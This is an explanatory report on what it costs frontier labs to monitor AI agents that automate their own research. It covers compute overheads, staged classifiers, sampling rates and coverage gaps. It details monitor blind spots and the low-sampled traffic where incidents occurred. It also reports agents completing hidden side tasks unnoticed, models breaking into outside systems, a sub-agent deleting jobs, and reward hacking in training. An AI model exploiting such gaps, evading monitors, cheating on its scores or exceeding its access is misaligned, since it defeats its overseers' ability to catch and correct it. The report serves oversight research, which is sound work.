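# The cost of independent checks on automated AI research inside frontier labs

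## What is being checked when AI does a lab's own research, and who checks it?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to help build their successors. At Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors, AI agents write code, start experiments, look after training runs and draft conclusions. An agent is a model that can run programs and keep working on a task, sometimes for hours, without a person typing each instruction. Agents make mistakes and sometimes cheat on their tasks, so the labs check their work. Other models read through what the agents did, engineers review code, and outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. These checks take computing power, time and staff that a lab could have put into research. Most of the public figures on how much they take, and on whether a company with rivals close behind will keep doing them,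 date from 2026.

A lab's use of its own models for its own work is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and notes that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get. Researchers often start working with a new model before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with staff of the leading labs. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). A safety test in the weeks before a launch comes too late for this kind of use, and would not cover a model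 with no planned launch.

### One task, from idea to training system

Suppose a researcher suspects that the next model would learn more from a different mix of practice tasks. To test this, the researcher and some agents go through the research loop once. In this loop, agents propose, code, run and analyse experiments whose results improve the next agents.

The research idea still usually comes from a person. OpenAI's researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers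 in later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named. Checking an idea means reading a plan before the lab has spent anything on it.

Next the agent writes the code. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated monitor, which reads an agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning, can check each command as the agent issues it. Ordinary software tests can also run at this stage.

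The next step is the experiment, a small training run that compares the old mix of tasks with the new one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time when launching them. A check can hold the launch until somebody approves it, or it can monitor the run and stop it partway.

When the run ends, the agent interprets the numbers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 58% of analytical assignments unaided between August and October, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. A good score can also mislead. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored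 them on how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, but their method did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. Anyone checking the analysis must therefore judge whether the score measured the right thing, which takes longer than confirming the score.

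Last, the change goes into the system that trains the next model. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. This is the last stage at which an error is easy to catch. After the merge, the new mix of tasks starts to shape a model that will itself write code and run experiments.

Anthropic has described how errors travel along that route. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in a software environment that scores the results. If the scoring has a flaw, the model learns to exploit it. Agents help build these environments. At the workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of one frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them.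 When it did check, it flagged over 10% of those in production use for faults ranging from exploitable scoring to misconfiguration.

To find out what such faults do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations the resulting model took potentially harmful actions to raise its scores, to a degree that the company's released models did not. All of the environments in the test were flawed, a far higher share than in any real training run. The test shows that bad training material can make a model behave badly well outside the task where it learned to do so, but not how much damage a few per cent of such material would do.

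### How automated the work is, and how much faster

Agents already work more hours at OpenAI than researchers do. In October 2026, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, eleven times the figure for May, Infobae reports. At the company's list prices, the median researcher's daily usage would have cost $2,400, and usage at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

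Agents' success on longer tasks has also risen quickly, though they still fail at more than half of them when working alone. They completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

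None of this directly measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to derive a better estimate from that figure. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth what it was before 2025, applied several standard economic models, and found in every one that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But doubling researchers' output does not double a lab's speed, because everyone's experiments compete for the same chips. OpenAI has warned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

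According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude produced a "large majority" of merged code and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July.

On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a newer and higher estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's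 estimate with Anthropic's two previous ones, at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier and then about 1.7. The estimate rose partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If the causes add up, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra 1.0 in a twofold speed-up, so AI alone would give a speed-up of 1.8. The August and November statements are therefore closer than they looked in the headlines. Staff estimates are far higher. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model put themselves at around twelve times their unaided productivity. METR rightly treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering the Slack poll. METR heard in interviews that most of the gain comes from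 AI assisting people, though fully autonomous work is likely to matter more soon.

The difference between 1.5 and 1.9 matters to forecasters. Earlier in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, explained how it prefers to predict when AI will fully automate coding. It takes the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at the labs, subtracts one, and extrapolates how fast the remainder doubles. On that scale 1.5 counts as 0.5 and 1.9 as 0.9, which is most of a doubling. METR's figure is for a whole lab's progress, so it cannot go straight into the formula. In November the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress feeds on itself, would come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind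 such warnings.

It is unclear how far outsiders can rely on the doubling, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

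### Who does the checking

A checker is anything that examines an agent's work and can raise an alarm or stop it. Labs can choose from six main kinds.

| Checker | What it examines | What ties it to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifier, a small program that looks for known patterns in the numbers inside a model as it runs | The agent's internal state | Relies on the agent's own internals and finds only what its builders trained it to find |
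| The same model | Actions, code, written reasoning | Same training, so probably the same blind spots |
| An older or weaker model from the same lab | The same material, with less grasp of it | Much of the same data and methods |
| A model from another developer | Whatever the lab will show to a rival's system | Separate training, overlapping public data |
| An employee | Code, results, cases that monitors flag | Different mistakes, same employer and deadlines |
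| An outside evaluator | Whatever the lab opens up | Separate employer, but the lab controls access |

A checker is independent to the extent that its mistakes and incentives are not tied to those of the agent it checks. These two conditions matter for different reasons.

A reviewer catches fewer mistakes when it shares the misunderstanding that caused them. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one change out of a hundred, and a reviewer misses one in ten of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, one change in a thousand goes through with a serious fault. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the agent, with the same misunderstanding, it might miss nine in ten. Nine changes in a thousand then go through with a serious fault, and the lab has paid for a review that caught only one error in ten. The two reviewers may still appear equally skilled if the lab tested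 them on errors that came from somewhere other than the agent.

That last point affects the best-known figure for automated review. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. It presented the result as Claude catching what some very good engineers had missed. Claude is a fairly independent check on human engineers, but it now both writes and reviews most of the company's code, which makes its review less independent. Some measurements of progress have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, but another Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

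A checker's incentives matter too. Stix and colleagues worry that "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, could enter the research pipeline unnoticed. A copy of such a system, if it had the same goals, would have the same reason to let bad work pass. People face more ordinary pressures. An employee may see an error but still have a deadline for a training run. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as mistaken, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

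Outside evaluators don't work under the deadline, but they still depend on the labs in some ways. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, though it can also decline to. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automated research, and published both its original review and an updated one. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised a further review if any other changes materially affected its opinions. However, METR was reviewing a written argument, and an evaluator doing that kind of work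 can't stop an agent that is about to run a bad command.

### When the check happens, and what it uses up

A blocking check has to pass before an agent's action goes ahead, while offline monitoring reviews the action afterwards, so the agent never waits. Labs use both. Anthropic's April 2026 update on alignment risk separated the two, putting automated review of stored transcripts in one group and AI-assisted code review, classifiers that block actions, and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in the other. After models under test gained unauthorised access to outside systems in July 2026, the company added a classifier to its testing environments that stops a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For most other internal use of its strongest agents, it expanded offline monitoring instead.

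What is checked and who checks it largely determine which kinds of overhead a lab takes on. Checking uses computing power and staff attention, makes work wait, and leads the lab to stop some work or never do it.

Computing power is the easiest resource to count. A monitor is usually a model too, and it has to read what the agent produced, so it uses more computing power as the agent does more. OpenAI puts this use at about 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored agents, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

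Only blocking checks make an agent wait, and the researcher running it doesn't necessarily wait too. Two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest, so when one agent stalls, its owner can turn to another. But if the whole experiment depends on the stalled step, the researcher is delayed as well.

Staff attention is scarcer. Someone has to decide whether each flag is real, so false alarms take up staff time too. Anthropic hit this limit in the spring, when its monitors flagged environments faster than people could review them. The company expects the same problem with code, where human review would become the bottleneck to AI development if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes.

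Work that is stopped or never started is the hardest to measure. Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month from April while it rebuilt the system around them. The teams that owned the environments spent part of that month testing and repairing them, so not all of the time was lost. Experiments that researchers never propose because approval would take too long leave no record.

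A lab can also avoid the wait for a blocking check by running it offline instead, but it may then detect a problem only after the damage is done. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of cheating in the training of its Mythos Preview model only after the model had learned to cheat, and it discarded three days of training to return to a version that had not.

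## What do AI monitors cost in computing power, and what do labs leave unchecked?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to changing its weights in training. For every 100 chip-hours that agents use under the new system, the monitors use about 20 more.

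OpenAI requires the system wherever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in an evaluation. On 7 August, after concluding that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, the company extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools. The requirement does not cover work without tools or work by weaker models. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and did not extend to every run with tools. The company widened it after a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

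OpenAI cautions that the computing power needed for monitoring varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, and it gives no range. The 20% figure covers only inference, while reinforcement learning also uses computing power to adjust the model's weights. If generating the model's attempts took 70% of a run's computing power, monitoring them would add 14% to the run's total.

OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing power it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead. If monitored inference took up 30% of a lab's computing power, the monitors would need an extra 20% of that, or 6% of the total. The overhead would be 2% if the lab monitored 10% of its computing power, and 20% if it monitored everything at the same average rate. In the 30% case, a lab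 with a fixed stock of chips would have to fit 106 units of work where 100 fitted before, so it could do about 5.7% less of its other work.

At list prices, monitoring at 20% would have added $480 a day to the cost of the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October, and $4,600 a day at the 90th percentile. List prices probably overstate what the chips cost OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the expense on to customers, The Next Web reports.

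### Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a little

OpenAI keeps the figure down to 20 per cent by monitoring in stages. Activation classifiers check every token, the word-sized pieces in which a model reads and writes, that the agent produces. When a classifier flags something, the case goes to an automated investigator, and a hard case can go on to further investigators that use more and more computing power. The investigators read the agent's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events, looking for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system pages people only about likely serious violations.

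OpenAI promised a fuller account in August, and on 29 October it described the system in four layers, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Classifiers run first, then a model reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning, and then an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, the system also compares the case with network logs. By then OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

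The expected cost of such a system is the cost of each stage multiplied by the share of activity that reaches it, added up over the stages. Write *c* for what a stage costs, as a fraction of what the agent spent on the activity under review, and *r* for the share of all activity that gets that far. The first stage sees everything, so its *r* is 1:

overhead = *c*₁ + *r*₂*c*₂ + *r*₃*c*₃ + …

The stage costs in this example are invented, and chosen so that the total matches OpenAI's estimate.

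| Stage | Cost relative to the agent's own work | Share of activity reaching it | Added overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation classifier | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Model that reads the transcript | 150% | 10% | 15% |
| Investigating agent | 2,000% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Total | | | 20% |

The investigator uses twenty times as much computing power as the work it examines, but accounts for only a fifth of the monitoring overhead. Most of the overhead depends on how often the classifier passes something on. If it passed on twice as much, so that 20% of activity reached the second stage and 0.4% the third, the overhead would rise from 20% to 39%. Halving the computing power used by the classifier itself would save half a percentage point. This may be part of why OpenAI's overhead varies so much between workloads. In a cybersecurity evaluation, where agents are supposed to break into systems, a classifier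 would have far more to pass on than in routine coding.

A lab can save computing power by making the early stages less sensitive, but those stages then discard real problems along with false alarms. If each of three stages passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, 73% get through all three. In Anthropic's own tests, the filter behind its monitors cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks random losses are probably tolerable, because the monitors would have other chances to catch a misbehaving model. He worries more about losses that follow a pattern, since they could hide the same kind of behaviour every time.

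Anthropic's search of transcripts after the summer's incidents shows how much reviewing a first stage can save. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, such as web addresses. The scan picked out 9.2 million, about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. Without the scan, Claude would have had to review 52 times as many transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

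That first stage was easy because Anthropic knew what it was looking for. A monitor watching for any kind of sabotage has nothing as specific as a web address to search for. An earlier, smaller search had also gone wrong at the selection stage. To move quickly in July, Anthropic had an agent find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and it scanned about 141,000. The agent missed a further set, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed that set only in August, while gathering material for METR.

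### What a single check costs

Two research papers from 2026 measure individual checks on models much smaller than those the labs use. The larger set of measurements comes from *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), which tested four open-weight agents on tasks with simulated tools. Each task came in two versions that differed in a single fact, such as the status of a ticket, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a critical action. The paper compared two ways of catching an agent about to break the rule. One was a readout of the agent's internal state, which amounts to a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed. The other was a reasoning monitor, a language model that read the history and the agent's written reasoning, about 4,000 tokens for each action.

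The readout used about a hundred-millionth of the computing power of the agent's turn. The reasoning monitor used several times as much as the turn and took 33 seconds per call. The last column below shows what share of an agent's actions each monitor could read before the overhead passed OpenAI's figure of 20%. It is 20% divided by the monitor's computing power relative to the turn's.

| Agent | Operations in one turn of the agent | Monitor's cost as a multiple of that turn | Share of actions it could read for 20% overhead |
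|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 32 trillion | 4.0 | 5% |
| Muse | 14 trillion | 7.7 | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 2.8 trillion | 41.2 | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss | 1.7 trillion | 63.9 | 0.3% |

The monitor needed about the same amount of computing in every row, between 110 and 130 trillion operations. The multiples differ because some agents need less computing than others. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss use only a small part of their weights for each token, so their turns take little computing and a full-sized monitor takes a lot by comparison. As agents become more efficient, a monitor that does not improve with them uses a growing share of the total computing.

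These multiples would probably be lower inside a frontier lab. The four agents have between 20 and 30 billion parameters, and a lab's best agents are likely to be far larger and to reason for longer before acting, so a monitor of the same size would add proportionally less compute. Still, given the table, it is hard to believe that a lab could have a reasoning model study every action with only 20% more compute, so the classifiers have to clear nearly all actions without it.

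They may be good enough for that. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations at the moment of decision, depending on the agent, but it also flagged 7% to 14% of critical actions that were allowed. The reasoning monitor was slightly better overall at telling the two apart, and it prevented about as many violations when the alarm rates were matched. The argument for the readout is therefore that it takes almost no computing power, as Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge. The readout had a clearer advantage at a later point, when it was better than the monitor at predicting false reports by agents that had been told to keep permissions out of their reasoning.

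The readout detects whether the agent *believes* an action is forbidden, so in real use it can miss forbidden actions that the agent thinks are allowed. When an attacker planted an instruction that appeared to come from the user, the agents took it as permission, and the readout did not flag their actions until the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks of that kind. An agent that misunderstands what it may do would pose the same problem. The researchers also did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the readout.

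A monitor that reads text can also need less computing power if it is small and trained for the job. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two graphics processors to train a seven-billion-parameter model to follow a team of agents as they work and raise an alarm at the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. The small model raised false alarms in 2.4% of sound runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. In failed runs, it found the exact step of the error slightly more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, 59.5% of the time against 54.0%.

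False alarms at this rate can use more computing power than the monitor itself, since each one sends a sound run to the next stage. In a thousand sound runs, the small auditor would cause 24 needless investigations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cause 432. If each investigation used as much computing power as the run it examined, false alarms alone would add 2.4% to the runs' computing power with the small auditor and 43% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

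The results come from mathematics problems, short programs and questions that agents answer by searching the web, which are very different from a training experiment that runs for days. The auditor's lead was already much smaller on the web tasks than in mathematics. The auditor also learned to look for mistakes that make a task fail, so a lab would need a different monitor to catch an agent that completes its task by forbidden means.

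Rereading earlier steps adds to the computing needed to monitor long runs. Zhang and colleagues had their auditor judge the whole run so far after every step. If the steps are equally long and the auditor starts from the beginning each time, it reads 5,050 steps' worth of text in a 100-step run, about 50 times the length of the finished transcript. A lab can avoid most of this extra computing by caching, or storing the monitor's intermediate results for text it has already processed. (The multiples in the table above already assume caching.) Offline monitoring is a simpler solution, because the monitor can read the run once, after it ends.

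### Reading a sample

A lab can also save computing power by checking only some of its AI activity. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a computer security blog, tabulates the sampling rates for offline monitoring, and thezvi's condensed version of the same passage gives the same rates. The highest rate is thousands of times the lowest. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task.

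| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads | Exchanges needed for a 95% chance that it reads at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All | 1 |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 59 |
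| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else, inconsistently | Prompt and output | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. If a monitor reads a share *s* of exchanges at random, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* exchanges showing some behaviour is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance of detection is lower, because a monitor can read an exchange and miss what is wrong with it.

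A monitor that reads only an agent's output uses less compute than one that also reads the prompt. The prompt contains the conversation so far, including files the agent has opened and results it has received, and after a few hours it can be many times longer than the agent's next message. Anthropic therefore runs an output-only monitor widely and runs the fuller monitor on a sample, plus everything the first monitor flags. ai.rud.is reports that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the fuller monitor at some point. That is more than the 25% sampling rate might suggest, presumably because an exchange sampled late in a task includes much of the earlier conversation.

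Anthropic argues that partial coverage may be enough. As thezvi summarises the argument, a model that wanted to do something catastrophic would have to think about it a great deal before succeeding even once, and the monitors would catch it at least once along the way. The table shows where this works. On the main coding scaffolds, a model would have only about ten exchanges to plan in before a monitor had probably read one of them. On traffic sampled at 0.2%, it could have hundreds. Sampling at that rate can measure how common a habit is, but it is unlikely to catch a single bad decision.

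thezvi doubts the argument for another reason, which is that labs already detect and tolerate plenty of lesser misbehaviour, so early signs of something worse might not stand out. He also objects to leaving out steps in which the agent uses no tools. Anthropic's reasoning is that such steps cannot do harm directly. thezvi would give every kind of activity some random chance of review, however harmless it seems, so that a model could never know it was in a safe place to plan.

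Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. It withheld the details from the public version. To reassure readers, it notes that Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. That result is useful if the models answered honestly, but a model that planned to exploit a gap would have good reason not to name it.

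All of the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has since explained that it had spent months building up the monitoring of its internal coding agents and had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It wrote that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

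### Agents that no monitor read

Sampling gives every exchange in the pool some chance of review, but other activity at the labs had no chance of being reviewed, usually because of an old setting or a fault that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic's August Risk Report discloses the clearest case. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged the employee's AI use nor covered it with offline monitoring. Because of instructions left over from an earlier setup, the agent started unmonitored sub-agents that ran without permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff found out because those jobs were missing.

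Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. If Anthropic is right, the kind of monitor that uses the least computing power might well have missed the deletion. Such a monitor, like the readout in *The Agent Knew*, responds to an agent's belief that it is breaking a rule, and this sub-agent thought it was deleting its own work. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it says would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without permission checks. When it published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

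A lab can also miss activity it believes it is monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed from May to July, Diario TI reports. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they identified. But in late October the system still sent staff no alerts about internal Codex traffic, so a monitor could flag a coding agent without anyone finding out right away.

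Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap earlier in the year. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of it in a project that ended in March. He found that a bug was leaving calls to sub-agents unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Because agents hand much of their work to sub-agents, a monitor that reads only the main agent sees the instructions and the final result but little of what happened in between.

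A third gap, the longest, involved people rather than research agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rate Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. They had some 133 million exchanges with the model. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs showed no sign of a problem. Anthropic later had a model review the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

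None of these figures measures coverage across a whole lab. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors can see it, but gives no percentage. METR's later review does not provide this measurement either. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they were assessing Anthropic's description of its monitoring. Diario TI reports that they agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were strong. If that is right, the present coverage will be less adequate for the next generation of models.

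Anthropic gave investors a similar warning on 26 October in its filing for a stock market listing. The company acknowledged that monitoring does not cover every internal or external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

Before its models can automate AI research to the degree set out in its safety policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse the logs, which it calls "eyes on everything". thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to meeting its goals for that stage.

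Suppose that reading a piece of traffic in full takes a fifth of the computing power that produced it. Reading a 0.2% sample would then add an overhead of 0.04%, too little for anyone to notice. Reading all the traffic would multiply the monitors' work by 500 and raise the overhead to 20%, unless a first stage that used less computing power cleared most of it. Keeping logs takes far fewer resources, because they only need storage until there is a reason for a model to read them. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents it had missed because it had kept them, but it had nothing to search for the agent that deleted the jobs.

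## What does it add to the cost if the checker must be weaker or different from the agent?

A lab's newest model is usually the best monitor it can run, but it is also the most likely to share the agent's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims. An older model, a smaller one or one from another developer may be more independent, but it will usually miss more and raise more false alarms, which staff have to clear.

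OpenAI and Anthropic have handled this differently. In March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. Critics objected that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed this was a concern, but thought the strongest models were still the right main monitors, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came from an obsession with completing the task. The researcher added that OpenAI ran several monitors over each agent's work, some of them older models.

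Anthropic's main monitors have been older than its best agents. In April it was using Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the gap in ability between the two as larger than that between previous releases. By August Anthropic had upgraded the monitor that reads whole conversations to Opus 4.8, but the one that reads only outputs was still Opus 4.6, according to ai.rud.is. The agents had improved too, with Model 2 scoring 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, thezvi reports. Anthropic may have kept the older monitors for cost or convenience as much as for independence, but its results are the best public evidence on how a lab fares when its monitor is weaker than its agents.

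### What a weaker monitor misses

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested monitors and agents of many strengths against each other. Each agent had a main task, which the monitor was told about, and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. The six main tasks included looking up an election result and working out the structure of a molecule. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing a software package with a known security flaw. The monitor read a transcript and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task. METR set the alarm threshold separately for each pairing, so that 5% of innocent runs would set it off and no monitor could score better just by flagging more runs.

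METR measured a model's strength by its time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons completed more of them unnoticed. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the two horizons helped predict how often the agent would complete a side task unnoticed.

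If that holds more widely, a lab cannot keep one trusted old model as its monitor for years. If time horizons double every six months, an agent will have four times the horizon of a monitor one year older and sixteen times the horizon of a monitor two years older. The lab would have to make up for the growing gap with more human review or additional monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says such experiments can show which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply labs can implement them.

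The weaker monitors failed in several ways. GPT-4 Turbo missed an agent that downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes. GPT-4o detected an agent doing the same thing but classified it as possibly part of the assignment. Some old models could not process the longest transcripts. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not fit 23% of runs, and METR counted those as runs with no alarm. A lab could split long transcripts into pieces, but it would have to run the monitor more times and might separate a suspicious action from the context that explains it.

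The direction of METR's results is more reliable than their size. METR used few tasks, many of them short, and had not pushed the agents to get better at hiding. Even with 120 innocent runs, about six determined where the alarm threshold fell, and the widest confidence intervals spanned about 50 percentage points.

Anthropic's tests suggest that a monitor one generation behind can still catch much of a newer model's misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 flagged 93% of 69 runs in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side objective, and every transcript in a synthetic set of dangerous or scheming behaviour. It flagged five of seven real transcripts that Anthropic had selected for recklessness or security risk. The cheaper output-only monitor flagged 72% of a set of synthetic examples of reasoning about misbehaviour, and sometimes missed cases where the model had considered a bad action and then rejected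 it.

Those tests mostly measured whether the first monitor raised an alarm, but a later stage may be the weakest. A stronger first monitor would not have helped with two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first monitor, Opus 4.6, flagged both, but the next stage of the system did not pass them on to staff, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous behaviour.

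### Does a different model make different mistakes?

The cheapest reviewer is the agent itself, at the end of the same conversation, because it has already processed everything it needs to judge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions in two ways, either as something the model had just done or as material a user had supplied in a new conversation. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

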